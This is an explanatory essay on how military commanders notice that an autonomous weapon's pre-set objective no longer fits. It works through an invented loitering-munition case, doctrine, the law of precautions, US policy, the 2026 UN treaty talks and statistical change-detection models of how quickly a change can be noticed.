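# How commanders notice that an autonomous military mission's objective no longer fits

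## What it means for a mission's objective to stop fitting

Armed forces usually set a mission's objective before launch. This pre-specified objective consists of a target or type of target, a task, an area, a time window and some measure of success. It rests on assumptions about the enemy, the place and the reason for fighting there. If an assumption is false, or becomes false during the mission, a force can follow its orders exactly and achieve nothing, or do harm that its commander never wanted. Commanders had this problem long before computers, but weapons that pick their own targets after launch change it, because the person who knows the mission's purpose may no longer be the one looking at the target.

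In an invented example, a captain launches a loitering munition at 14:00. This is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives on it. The captain has set it to attack tracked armoured carriers inside a box four kilometres by three for 40 minutes, and the mission will count as a success if three carriers are destroyed. The captain ordered the attack because the brigade must cross a bridge ten kilometres to the west before dark, and an enemy company in those carriers could reach it first. Software on board compares the camera image with stored pictures of the carrier, and the munition needs no further permission to dive. An operator watches the video, and the captain can call off the attack.

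A weapon like this is an autonomous weapon system, which a US Department of Defense directive defines as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) calls this the most commonly cited definition, but adds that no definition is universally accepted and that most of the literature treats autonomy as a matter of degree. The operator's job is supervisory control, which means setting goals for an automated system, watching it and stepping in when needed.

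Now let three things go wrong, each on its own.

- At 22:00 the night before, the enemy company moved into pickup trucks and left its carriers under some trees, out of fuel, as decoys.
- At 14:12 a column of refugees turns off the main road and starts across the box, on foot and on tractors.
- At 14:20 a ceasefire takes effect.

Each of these is a changed condition, meaning a fact about the target, the surroundings or the purpose of the mission that differs from what the objective assumed. After the swap, the munition will destroy empty carriers while the company drives to the bridge. With the refugees nearby, the carriers are still military targets, but a strike beside the column could kill people the captain never meant to endanger, and the law may then oblige the captain to stop. The ceasefire changes nothing in the box, where the carriers remain and the road is clear, but a strike would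 now be a disaster.

### Changes in the target, the surroundings and the purpose

The three cases differ most in where their signs appear. A change in the target is visible only at the target, if at all, and often only to someone who looks for details the objective doesn't require, such as a cold engine or a lack of tracks in the mud. A change in the surroundings may be in plain view, but software that matches only carriers will miss a crowd. A change of purpose leaves no trace in the area for the munition's camera to detect. News of the ceasefire comes by radio from a headquarters.

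Engineers who build civilian robots have drawn similar lines. Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems*, sorted the reasons why a robot may have to change its behaviour into six categories, and three of them come close to the cases above. Under knowledge they list "knowledge drift", in which assumptions that once held go out of date: the robot's map has a corridor as free, and its sensors find an obstacle there. Under environment they list changes in the operating context, such as a rover meeting a kind of terrain that nobody planned for. Under mission they list the "outdated mission", whose objectives are already achieved, have become impossible, or are no longer required. Their example is a robot on its way to inspect an area that another robot has already covered. (The munition has a version of this too. Friendly artillery may have destroyed the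 company at 13:55.)

A robot can discover knowledge drift through its sensors, or by comparing its own performance with what it expected. For the outdated mission, the trigger is the detection that the objective no longer applies, but the paper names no source for that detection. The 46 robotics practitioners who answered the questionnaire rated all the needs as relevant, with averages between 3.96 and 4.28 out of 5, but some commented that mission changes matter less for continuous adaptation because they usually happen at a higher planning level. This assumes that people at that level will know when the objective no longer applies, which may be fair in a warehouse but is in doubt on a battlefield.

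The practitioners also stressed that the needs overlap, and they do for the munition too. If the software mistakes the refugees' tractors for tracked carriers, a change in the surroundings also causes an error about the target.

### Stale at launch, or overtaken after launch

The vehicles were swapped sixteen hours before take-off, so the objective was stale at launch, meaning its assumptions were already false when the mission began. The refugees and the ceasefire came later, and an objective that no longer fits because of them has been overtaken after launch. Each kind of misfit can arise before or after launch. If the ceasefire had begun at 13:50, before launch, and the captain had not heard about it, the purpose would have been stale at launch.

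The detection delay is the time from a change to the moment when someone able to stop or alter the mission recognises it. For the swap, the delay had already lasted sixteen hours when the munition left the ground. A scout who saw the trucks at dawn but had no radio did not end the delay, because the scout could not stop or alter the mission.

An operator can watch the video with full attention and still miss a stale objective, because nothing on the screen changes. The same carriers are under the same trees at 14:00 and at 14:30. To catch the problem, someone has to go back to what the planners assumed and ask whether it was ever true. Staffs can easily monitor a mission without doing this. The U.S. Army's *Critical Information for Informed Decision Making* describes a division that assessed its operation every day but did not deliberately revisit its planning assumptions. One division doesn't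 show how common the problem is, but the same thing can happen to other staffs, because a daily assessment measures progress from an initial understanding of the situation and can leave that understanding unexamined.

### What the mission is for, and how a staff measures it

The munition has only the objective. The bridge exists only in the captain's mind and in the brigade's orders, as part of the commander's intent, a short statement of why a force undertakes a mission and what end it should reach. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) divides intent into a purpose and one or more objectives. Knowing the purpose lets people carry on without new orders "even when actions do not unfold as planned" and exploit things that go better than expected. A lieutenant who knows about the bridge and sees pickup trucks heading west can tell without being told that the carriers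 no longer matter.

The intent points to an end state, the situation that should exist when the operation is over. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) links a single strike to that end state through several levels: actions create effects, effects add up to decisive conditions (circumstances that give a marked advantage), decisive conditions achieve objectives, and objectives lead to the end state. The captain's three carriers belong to the lowest level. A change can break the chain at any level, and the higher the break, the less of it anyone can see from below. The end state itself can also stop fitting, and NATO expects commanders to keep checking whether the original is "still valid and attainable".

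Hepworth and colleagues argue that people should command machines as they command subordinates, by giving them an intent and limits and leaving the execution to them. They acknowledge that machines do not yet fully support this. Their table of the principles behind this style of command reproduces a 2020 assessment by Bunker, which marks commander's intent as "Yes and No" for machines and mutual trust as no. Rostamnia and colleagues list the lack of a representation of purpose among the limits of behaviour trees, a common way of programming robots. A robot programmed this way can have a rule for a blocked road but no representation of why it is on the road.

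Staffs track a mission with two kinds of measure. A measure of performance shows whether people and machines carried out their tasks, such as destroying carriers or flying sorties. A measure of effectiveness shows whether those tasks are producing the intended result, here keeping the enemy company off the bridge. In the decoy case, the munition and its two successors score three out of three on performance while the enemy reaches the bridge on time. For this reason, NATO tells staffs to keep the two measures separate and warns that assessment must not become mechanical. The *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, which summarizes the US joint planning manual, similarly describes assessment as measuring progress toward a task, an effect, an objective or an end state. A commander who looks only at progress toward tasks can see nothing but good numbers after the objective has stopped fitting, and commanders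 in real wars have made this mistake.

### How staffs plan to notice

Under military doctrine, planners prepare in advance to notice when an objective no longer fits. They write down their assumptions, and under NATO's rules an assumption must be logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue. If an assumption becomes false, the staff has to plan a branch, an alternative course that answers a "what if?" question. Planners also mark decision points, which are events in time or space when they expect the commander will have to make a decision. To each decision point they attach the commander's critical information requirements, the few things the commander must know to decide in time. Some concern the enemy and the environment, and others concern the commander's own forces. The staff may propose these requirements, but only the commander can approve them.

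NATO's worked example is deciding when to move from a main supply base to an alternative one. If the high threat of a ground attack has degraded the main base for more than two weeks, and if the alternative base is ready, local forces can guard it and the commander has authority to move there, then the staff recommends the move. The captain could write a shorter rule of the same kind on a card: "If civilians come within a kilometre of the box, and the link to the munition works, then decide whether to abort."

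Bolton and Prescott (2024), in *Commander's Critical Information Requirements*, advise US staffs to build these tables by first listing the decisions the commander may face, then working out what information each one needs. They wrote the article because they kept seeing staffs get this wrong. They report that headquarters in exercises "continue to fight from their original plan" while the situation changes. They also report that many units lack a reporting system that would keep the requirements relevant, and that many confuse the requirements with the list of serious incidents that must be reported to the commander whether or not a decision depends on them. They draw on personal observation and the US military's databases of lessons learned but give no counts, so the article shows that units with the doctrine do not always follow it, but not how common the failure is.

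Even when a staff does everything right, an if-then table covers only the changes that somebody thought of. A careful captain would list civilians and a ceasefire, but might well not list the enemy changing vehicles and parking the old ones where they would be found. The table may also make unlisted changes harder to notice, because the staff directs cameras and analysts towards the listed questions and away from everything else. NATO relies on people to counter this. Red teams attack the plan's logic before and during execution, and an outside dissenter questions what the planning group takes for granted.

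The other limit is tempo. NATO wrote both manuals mainly for large headquarters, where working groups prepare recommendations and an assessment board presents them to the commander. Bolton and Prescott think a joint headquarters is unlikely to make any decisions within its short-term planning horizon. A 40-minute mission can begin and end between two meetings. To notice that the objective no longer fits, the captain and the operator will have to rely on the preparation before launch and on what they can see and hear during the flight.

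### From the change to the correction

A correction takes six steps, and each can fail separately. With the refugee column they might go like this:

1. 14:12. The change happens: the column enters the box.
2. 14:13. The munition passes over that stretch of road, so a sensor could now show it.
3. 14:19. The operator, who has been busy with a second aircraft, looks back at the video and sees people.
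4. 14:22. The operator has worked out that they are refugees and not infantry, and has told the captain, who grasps what it means for the attack.
5. 14:23. The captain, who has the authority, decides to stop.
6. 14:24. The command reaches the munition.

The detection delay is ten minutes, and the whole chain takes twelve. Whether that is fast enough depends on when the munition finds a carrier. If it would not dive until 14:30, the chain finishes in time and no one is hurt. If it dives at 14:18, the operator is still looking at the other screen. Autonomy can help the operator notice sooner, but it can also shorten the time in which noticing is useful.

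The munition has a clear advantage at the second step, because it holds a camera over a road where an artillery crew firing from a map might have had none. But a weapon that needs no operator to choose its targets also needs no steady stream of pictures home, and a designer may be glad to leave the stream out because an enemy can jam it. Hepworth and colleagues count this in favour of delegation, since a machine that depends on a constant high-bandwidth link is brittle. It is, but the same link would have carried the picture of the refugees.

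Software can help with the third step by flagging movement at any hour, unaffected by boredom. But if a force uses the saving to put one person in charge of more aircraft, the added workload may offset the benefit of the alerts. It also makes change blindness more likely. The operator's six minutes are an ordinary example of this failure to see a visible change because attention was elsewhere when it happened.

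At the fourth step, a program that merges video, maps and radio reports may help the captain connect facts that would otherwise have been split among three people. It can also lead the captain to a conclusion too early. If the screen has already labelled the figures on the road as infantry, automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking, makes the captain less likely to look again. Hepworth and colleagues point out that software influences a commander's decisions even when it only depicts the situation and recommends nothing. An enemy can also interfere with this step. NATO uses US Air Force colonel John Boyd's model of decision-making, a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, to show that a force can disrupt its opponent at every stage. The empty carriers under the trees are an example of such disruption.

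Under NATO doctrine, a person makes the decision, which is the fifth step, and whoever exercises command remains responsible "despite automation". A machine can shorten this step by setting out options, but it cannot supply authority that the person lacks. Bolton and Prescott remind staffs that some decisions are above their own commander's authority, and the commander must then pass the matter up. They call the delay that follows a decision the "notice-to-effect" lag, which staffs can cut by drafting the orders for likely decisions in advance. For the munition, the equivalent is a one-button abort command.

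A fictional scenario from Hepworth and colleagues helps explain the sixth step. A commander sends a wounded, unconscious soldier to a field hospital on a robotic vehicle. The vehicle has orders to report at once if the risk of detection rises above set limits, and to send word, with a recommendation, if a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. Dust on the track slows the vehicle by 2 to 3 per cent, which is within its limits. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent to the journey. The vehicle's message fails in a communications dead zone, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when word arrives partway through.

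They offer this as a success for command by intent, and for an ambulance it probably is, but it is weaker evidence about weapons. Acting on the last known intent is safe in the story because the purpose never changes, since the soldier needs a surgeon throughout. For the munition at 14:20, the last known intent is wrong. What happens then depends on whether designers and commanders decided, much earlier, that a weapon that loses its link should carry on or hold off.

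### Missiles, autonomous weapons and software that proposes targets

Much of what researchers know about outdated objectives comes from systems unlike the captain's munition, and the chain helps in judging how much of that knowledge applies to the munition.

With a pre-programmed missile, a person picks the target, such as a building at certain coordinates, and the missile only flies there. The objective stops fitting if the enemy leaves the building or a school moves in. This is more likely to happen before launch, since planning may take weeks and the flight only minutes or hours. Unless the missile accepts new orders in flight, the last two steps of the chain are impossible after launch. An investigation of such a strike is therefore good evidence of how staffs recheck old information but poor evidence of how people supervise a weapon in flight.

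A target that has moved is less of a problem for an autonomous weapon, because the weapon looks for the carriers wherever they are in the box. Its weakness is that the target description can stop matching the intended target. "Tracked carrier" stood for "enemy company on its way to the bridge", and the munition will keep finding tracked carriers even when they are no longer part of a company heading there.

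AI software that proposes targets selects them but does not engage them. A person approves each proposal, and a separate weapon carries out the strike. The software therefore doesn't meet the definition of an autonomous weapon system, though it can supply targets to one, or to a missile. With this kind of software, the outdated fact is in the data. A record from March can appear in the same list as one from this morning, in the same typeface and with the same score. The person approving the proposal has a chance to notice that a record is old if the screen shows its date and there is time to ask about it.

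## What law and military policy require commanders to notice

If refugees enter the area under attack, the law may oblige the commander to call off the attack. The main rule is Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one or has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the attack can be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage.

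The United States never ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, also considers the duty customary law, which binds states regardless of the treaties they have joined. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025 and since updated, says commanders must do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack. Feasible means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Stopping a munition is feasible for a captain with a working link and an abort button, but a gun crew does not break the rule by failing to recall a shell it has already fired.

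The same article separately requires the attacker, before launch, to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The ICRC adds that the information must be up to date, and that the attacker must keep collecting it until launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. Roughly, the duty to verify deals with objectives that are stale at launch, and the duty to cancel deals with those overtaken after launch. In the decoy case, the captain's knowledge of the enemy company was sixteen hours old. Whether the captain broke the rule depends on what checks were feasible. If a drone with a heat-sensing camera was free at noon and could have shown that the engines were cold, the captain would have to explain why it wasn't used.

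Neither duty covers every way an objective can stop fitting. The refugees are a clear case, because the captain must weigh the harm to them against the value of the carriers. The decoys are a harder case. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The ICRC concludes that an object is no longer a lawful target once its destruction no longer offers such an advantage. That would rule out a burnt-out wreck, but a commander could reasonably still count a carrier that only lacks fuel as a military objective, because it could be back in action the next day.

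The ceasefire case is harder still. At 14:20 no civilian is near the carriers, and they are still armoured vehicles belonging to an enemy army. The strike would break the ceasefire, but it does not obviously meet either of the conditions in Article 57(2)(b). If the brigade had changed its route and no longer needed the bridge, the strike would waste a munition, which Article 57 does not forbid. The law of precautions requires commanders to notice changes that endanger the people and things it protects, but it leaves most other changes to military policy.

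### What "becomes apparent" demands when nobody is watching

If the designer had left out the video link, the munition would send nothing back, and it would not become apparent to anyone that the refugees had entered the box. Paragraph 2(b), taken alone, would then require nothing, so a force could avoid the duty by choosing not to monitor its weapons.

The other duties in Article 57 make that escape harder. An attacker must take constant care to spare civilians throughout an operation, and must choose weapons and methods with a view to minimising harm to them. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot in itself excuse failing to take a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. If the captain had a second munition on the truck, with a camera link and an abort command, these rules may require the captain to use it. The legal question then shifts from what happened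 at 14:12 to why, at 13:59, the captain chose a weapon that nobody could watch for a box beside a main road.

This argument applies only if the captain had a better choice. If the enemy is jamming every frequency, no available munition will send pictures, and the captain can't be faulted for doing without them. The captain still has a duty to think ahead. On the ICRC's reading, whoever activates an autonomous weapon must judge in advance whether every strike it could make would be lawful, across the whole area and period, and must allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes. Refugees on a main road near a front line are foreseeable. If the captain could neither exclude them from the box nor stop the munition when they came, the launch may have been unlawful on this reading, even though the box was empty at the time.

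The legal position is less clear if the munition's own software detects people on the road and nobody reads the alert. The ICRC holds that only humans can make the legal determination, and that a technical feature such as automatic deactivation does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions. That settles who is responsible, but not whether a fact can be "apparent" when it exists only in a log file. Even so, a commander whose system had recorded the refugees would presumably struggle to argue that nobody could have known about them.

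### The American rule on a commander's limits

US military policy has a more specific rule in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define that phrase. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on where and how a weapon operates.

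The more specific rule requires testing, training and doctrine to give enough confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame, an area and other constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

This rule would stop the captain's munition from drifting out of its box or searching past 14:40. It would not help with the decoys, because the munition finds tracked carriers inside the box and within the 40 minutes, as the captain intended. It would not help with the ceasefire either. Whether it would help with the refugees depends on whether the captain made the absence of civilians a constraint and whether the munition can detect a breach of it. The rule covers limits that a commander has set and a machine can measure. Its wording ties "intentions"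 to constraints on the engagement, not to broader aims such as the captain's wish to hold the bridge.

Other parts of the directive have the same gap. Operators must receive clear feedback on the system's status, and the department must be able to switch off deployed systems that show "unintended behavior", but a munition diving on an empty carrier is working properly and behaving as intended. The Department of Defense also requires its officials to monitor for changes in the operating environment that call for new tests. A modified weapon needs new approval from senior officials if its intended targets or surroundings differ substantially from those they approved before. Officials can use these provisions to identify a type of weapon that no longer suits the war it is in, but the process takes months, which is too slow to help a captain during a mission.

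An example in Just Security shows how hard the limits can be to interpret. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets, or a "specific target group", that an operator has selected. The operator selected a formation that no longer exists, and the directive does not settle how tightly an operator must define a group, so it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt single tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. The cautious answer would be to treat the scattering as a failure to stay within the operator's intentions, and so to stop or ask. But a force that expects the enemy to scatter every time would be tempted to define the group more loosely from the start.

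The directive also leaves out software that only proposes targets, because it applies only to weapons. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the department should treat the software that merges sensor data and selects targets as part of a weapon system. The directive's rules would then cover the stage at which old records can affect an attack.

According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the secretary of defense to issue an updated directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The government had published no new version by late September, according to 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a dispatch from the Chinese news agency Xinhua that relays reporting by the *Washington Post*. An unpublished revision is possible. The stop-or-ask rule described above comes from the January 2023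 version, and a later version could weaken or tighten it.

Congress may also write parts of the policy into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026) describes a draft of the annual defence bill that requires human judgement without detailing what it would look like. The draft would also require the Pentagon to report to Congress any incidents involving autonomous weapons. These reports could eventually give outsiders some evidence of how often the rules fail.

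### The case for supervision or tight limits

The ICRC thinks existing law severely restricts autonomous weapons, and it wants a treaty to spell the restrictions out. It argues that the user of such a weapon, unlike a soldier aiming a rifle, does not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. A captain who launches one might know only that something resembling a tracked carrier, somewhere in twelve square kilometres, may trigger a strike in the next 40 minutes. Yet the captain has to be sure that the strike will be lawful. Nobody can check every possible combination of target, place and time unless there are few of them, so the user can comply with the law only by keeping the number small.

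The paper therefore proposes limits on the duration of use, the area, the number of strikes and the type of target. Autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian lorry that an army has borrowed to carry troops is a lawful target only while it carries them, and a weapon that recognises the lorry by its shape cannot detect when that use has ended. The paper also proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, because a soldier who is a lawful target can be wounded or surrendering seconds later. The remaining weapons could be used only in places without civilians.

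In addition to these limits, the ICRC asks that a user be able to monitor the situation, intervene in time and switch the weapon off. It asks that a weapon that does not allow this destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves the purpose for which the user launched it. The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines already required drifting mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them. A timer in a mine cannot detect that the purpose has lapsed, but its designers assume that after an hour it probably has.

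Tight limits help mainly by reducing the number of changes anyone has to notice, not by making changes easier to notice. If the captain had set a ten-minute window, the munition would have stopped searching for targets at 14:10, before the refugees came and before the ceasefire, even with nobody watching. To continue, the captain would have had to launch again, and would have had a reason to look at the road first.

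With these limits, a carrier arriving at 14:25 gets through. The limits also don't help when the objective is already out of date at launch, since the munition can destroy a decoy in the first minute as easily as in the fortieth. The restriction to targets that are military by nature may even make this worse. Carriers are legally about as safe a category as the captain could choose, because their status rarely changes, but the enemy can exploit that stability by leaving them under a tree and driving away in something else. If the captain finds out and wants to switch the target description to pickup trucks, the ICRC warns that a weapon set to target soldiers' trucks may be triggered by similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. That risk is a good humanitarian reason to refuse the switch, but the enemy company then still reaches the bridge.

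The paper cites current practice to support its proposals. It reports that most autonomous weapons operate only where civilians are absent or kept out, and that humans supervise almost all of them in real time and can intervene. These are mainly defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles and shells. But practice is changing. The ICRC itself points to loitering munitions and swarms, and Just Security describes a Russian munition, deployed in February 2025, that can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator.

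### The case for judgement before activation

Other lawyers think the law leaves more room. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher set out an influential version of this view in their 2013 article *"Out of the Loop"*. They accept that weighing civilian harm against military advantage calls for human value judgements, but argue that people can make them beforehand, when they set the system's thresholds and decide to launch it into a particular place at a particular time. On this view, the law judges the decision to launch by what the person making it knew or should have found out.

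This view has considerable merit. The rule on excessive harm already concerns what an attacker can *expect*, so it has to be applied in advance. Armies have long used weapons that nobody can correct after firing, and an artillery shell does not become unlawful just because its crew cannot see where it lands. The duty to cancel an attack applies only when cancelling is feasible. If the law required a human to watch at every moment, it would prohibit cruise missiles as well as the captain's munition.

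Supporters can also point to the wording of Article 57. Paragraph 2(a) addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but paragraph 2(b) requires only that the attack be cancelled or suspended when the facts become apparent, without naming who must perceive them. If a munition's software recognises a crowd and breaks off within a second, civilians get the protection the rule was meant to give. In the refugee example, the human chain took twelve minutes. Requiring human supervision could leave people on the road worse off if it led a force to rely on the slow operator instead of the fast detector, or to return to unguided shells, which can't break off an attack.

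American policy fits this view fairly well. Under Directive 3000.09, engineers exercise judgement when they design and test the weapon, senior officials when they approve it (unless it is exempt), and commanders when they authorise its use. The operator also exercises judgement during the flight, but most of the decisions that determine what the weapon can hit are made before the last few seconds.

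Both sides accept that the legal judgement can be made in advance, but they disagree about how long it remains valid and what must support it. The ICRC says the legal assessment of an autonomous strike can only come before activation, because the weapon by definition needs no human afterwards. It treats activation as the start of the attack. The comparison with artillery weakens as missions get longer. A shell is in the air for about a minute, and few things change in that time. Refugees could arrive while a munition hunts for 40 minutes, and a weapon that waits for a week could still be active after the war ends. Even an excellent judgement at activation covers only the conditions in the target area at that time.

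The detector works well for changes that a camera can see and a programmer anticipated, but it can't detect a ceasefire. When judgement is spread over a long process, each person may also assume that someone else has checked. Engineers tested the munition against carriers, officials approved it for use against carriers, and the captain had a report of carriers in the box. They all did their jobs, but none asked whether the company was still in its vehicles.

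### Authorising actions in advance

Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher on the ethics of military robots, took the idea of early judgement further in a 2023 chapter on "advance control directives". She modelled these on advance care directives, in which people who are well set out which treatments to give or withhold if they later become unable to decide. Doctors then follow a decision that the patient had time to think about. Devitt proposed that commanders do something similar for machines that act too fast for people to follow or too slowly for them to stay attentive. The commander would set out beforehand what the system may do and under what conditions, and would accept responsibility for it.

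Writing down a mission's limits in advance lets commanders deliberate while they have time. A captain who has to write "no strike with civilians within a kilometre" at noon will probably do better than one who has to invent the rule at 14:19 while watching two aircraft. Investigators can also examine the document afterwards and see who authorised what.

But consent of this kind can go out of date, as doctors have long known. A patient may refuse a treatment in an advance directive at fifty, and a far gentler version may exist by the time they are seventy. Under English law, the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an advance refusal does not apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances exist which the patient did not anticipate and which would have affected the decision. The provision works because people at the bedside know about the new treatment and can ask whether it would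 have changed the patient's mind, including by calling the patient's family.

A munition out of contact has nobody in that position. An advance authorisation can list conditions for stopping, but like the staff's if-then tables, it covers only what somebody thought of. The ICRC argues that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions by themselves, because the duty to cancel continues while the attack is under way. The captain's directive also differs morally from a patient's, which concerns the patient's own body, because it puts at risk refugees who agreed to nothing.

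Advance authorisation can still be useful. An authorisation that expires after ten minutes, or lapses when the link fails, would deal with part of the problem. Like the ICRC's time limits, it would require a new decision before too much can change.

### The treaty talks of November 2026

States have discussed these questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a text. In September 2026, a group of government experts finished work on a draft that could have become the basis for binding rules. On the last day, American and Russian diplomats got several safeguards removed, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which cites the *Washington Post*. One safeguard required humans to review targets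 selected by AI. Others included a requirement that systems operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way (谭).

The deleted review requirement would have given someone a chance to notice that a target was out of date. The reviewer might still have missed this, because a reviewer's screen may not show how old a record is. Without the requirement, a state could accept the text and have no reviewer at all.

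The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By the mid-point, 98 states had declared support for a legally binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* (2026), an announcement by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The meeting ran over into Saturday 21 November and ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, because Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report.

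Instead, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold says this instrument has no clear content or settled legal status. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, explains that the experts will keep drafting until 2028 and that their recommendation will address whether the text should be binding. So the conference created no new duty to supervise an autonomous weapon or to limit how long it searches for targets. Armed forces are still subject to customary law, their own country's rules and, if their state is bound by it, Article 57.

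These texts set out what commanders ought to do but contain very little about what commanders manage to do. The ICRC reports that operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time, but gives no figures for how often an operator has stopped a mistaken attack, or how long it took. Directive 3000.09 requires confidence that a weapon will keep within its limits, but doesn't specify how quickly a person must recognise that the limits are the wrong ones. Even what counts as "feasible" depends on facts that lawyers have to get from elsewhere. If a trained operator watching two aircraft usually needs six minutes to see a column of refugees, a court can't sensibly expect the operator to do it in one, and a commander who knows this should hesitate before planning a mission that allows only four.

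## Models of how quickly a change can be noticed

A commander with an abort button can still be too slow to use it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), made this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He pointed out that a fast machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it works, by which time criticising it is useless. In the same way, a car may hit a wall before its driver can see the wall and brake.

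Missing information can be as bad as slow reactions. Wiener compared it to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but the patient can't stand because they don't signal where the limbs are. A captain who can abort a mission but can't see how it is going is in a similar position. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Nothing in the factory broke, and performance looked excellent throughout because it was measured in bottles per day.

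Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they "really desire". This is good advice for the decoy case, since the captain asked for carriers but wanted to stop a company. It doesn't help with the ceasefire, because the purpose was right at 14:00 and wrong at 14:20. Somebody has to notice such a change during the mission, and Wiener offered no way to work out how long that takes. Statisticians had been studying how to detect changes since the 1920s, to catch faults in factories.

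### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose the munition's camera is poor and trees line the road. When no one is on the road, one look in ten seems to show people, because of shadows and cattle. When the refugees are there, only one look in two shows them, because the trees hide them the rest of the time. A single sighting therefore proves little, and the operator has to decide how many sightings to wait for.

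The oldest method, from the 1920s and 1930s, is to raise an alarm whenever a single observation falls outside set limits. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, note that this ignores all earlier observations, which can make it very slow to detect small changes. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running score instead, in a test now called CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"). After each observation, the observer divides the probability of seeing it if the change had happened by the probability of seeing it if nothing had changed, then adds the logarithm of that ratio to the score. The observer resets the score to zero whenever it falls below zero, and raises the alarm when it reaches a threshold.

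For the munition, a sighting is five times as likely with refugees on the road as without them, so each sighting adds ln 5, or about 1.6, to the score. A look that shows nobody subtracts about 0.6. While the road is empty, the score falls by about 0.4 per look on average, and the resets keep it near zero. Once the column arrives, the score rises by about 0.5 per look on average. Without the resets, an hour of empty road would build up a large negative score, which sightings of the refugees would have to cancel before the alarm could sound.

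CUSUM can find changes that people can't see. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) plots a stream of random numbers whose average shifts, at the 500th number, by a tenth of their normal spread. The shift is invisible in the plot, but CUSUM detected it after 60 more numbers. Halving the alarm threshold would have sped up detection but also caused a false alarm at the 112th number.

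The American statistician Gary Lorden worked out the limits of this trade-off in 1971. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain in *Beyond boundaries*, Lorden considered every rule that raises, on average, no more than one false alarm in some number of looks, here called G. Lorden then measured each rule by its average delay in the worst case, meaning the least convenient moment for the change and the most misleading looks before it. For large G, no rule can get this delay below about

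ln(G) / D looks,

where D is the average information that each look gives about the change. (Its technical name is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it equals the average gain in Page's score per look after the change.) Page's test reaches the limit. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that, with a suitable threshold, it is exactly the best possible by Lorden's measure, for any G.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), a paper on detecting when a language model starts to make things up, explains the formula. To limit false alarms to one in G looks, a detector must collect ln(G) units of evidence before stopping, and each look supplies D units.

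If the captain accepts one false alarm in 1,000 looks and D is 0.5, the delay is 6.9 divided by 0.5, or about 14 looks. If refugees arrive at 14:12, an operator who looks once a minute would raise the alarm at about 14:26. In the first version of this story, it took five minutes to identify the refugees, tell the captain, decide and send the command. If it takes five minutes here too, the abort arrives at 14:31, after a munition that dives at 14:30 has struck.

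The delay depends on G only through its logarithm, so making false alarms much rarer adds relatively little time. One false alarm in 1,000 looks is about one in every 25 missions of 40 minutes. A captain who accepts one false alarm per mission could have the warning in about seven looks, while one who allows only one in a million looks would wait about 28. The figure of seven is rough because the formula is only approximate for small values of G.

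All these figures are for an ideal observer who knows how often shadows look like people, forgets nothing and adds correctly. Real operators will usually do worse. The next section discusses experiments on military displays that measure how often operators miss changes altogether.

### How autonomy changes the delay

Autonomy can change both D and the number of looks each system gets. The table below gives the delay for four invented arrangements, all with a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 looks.

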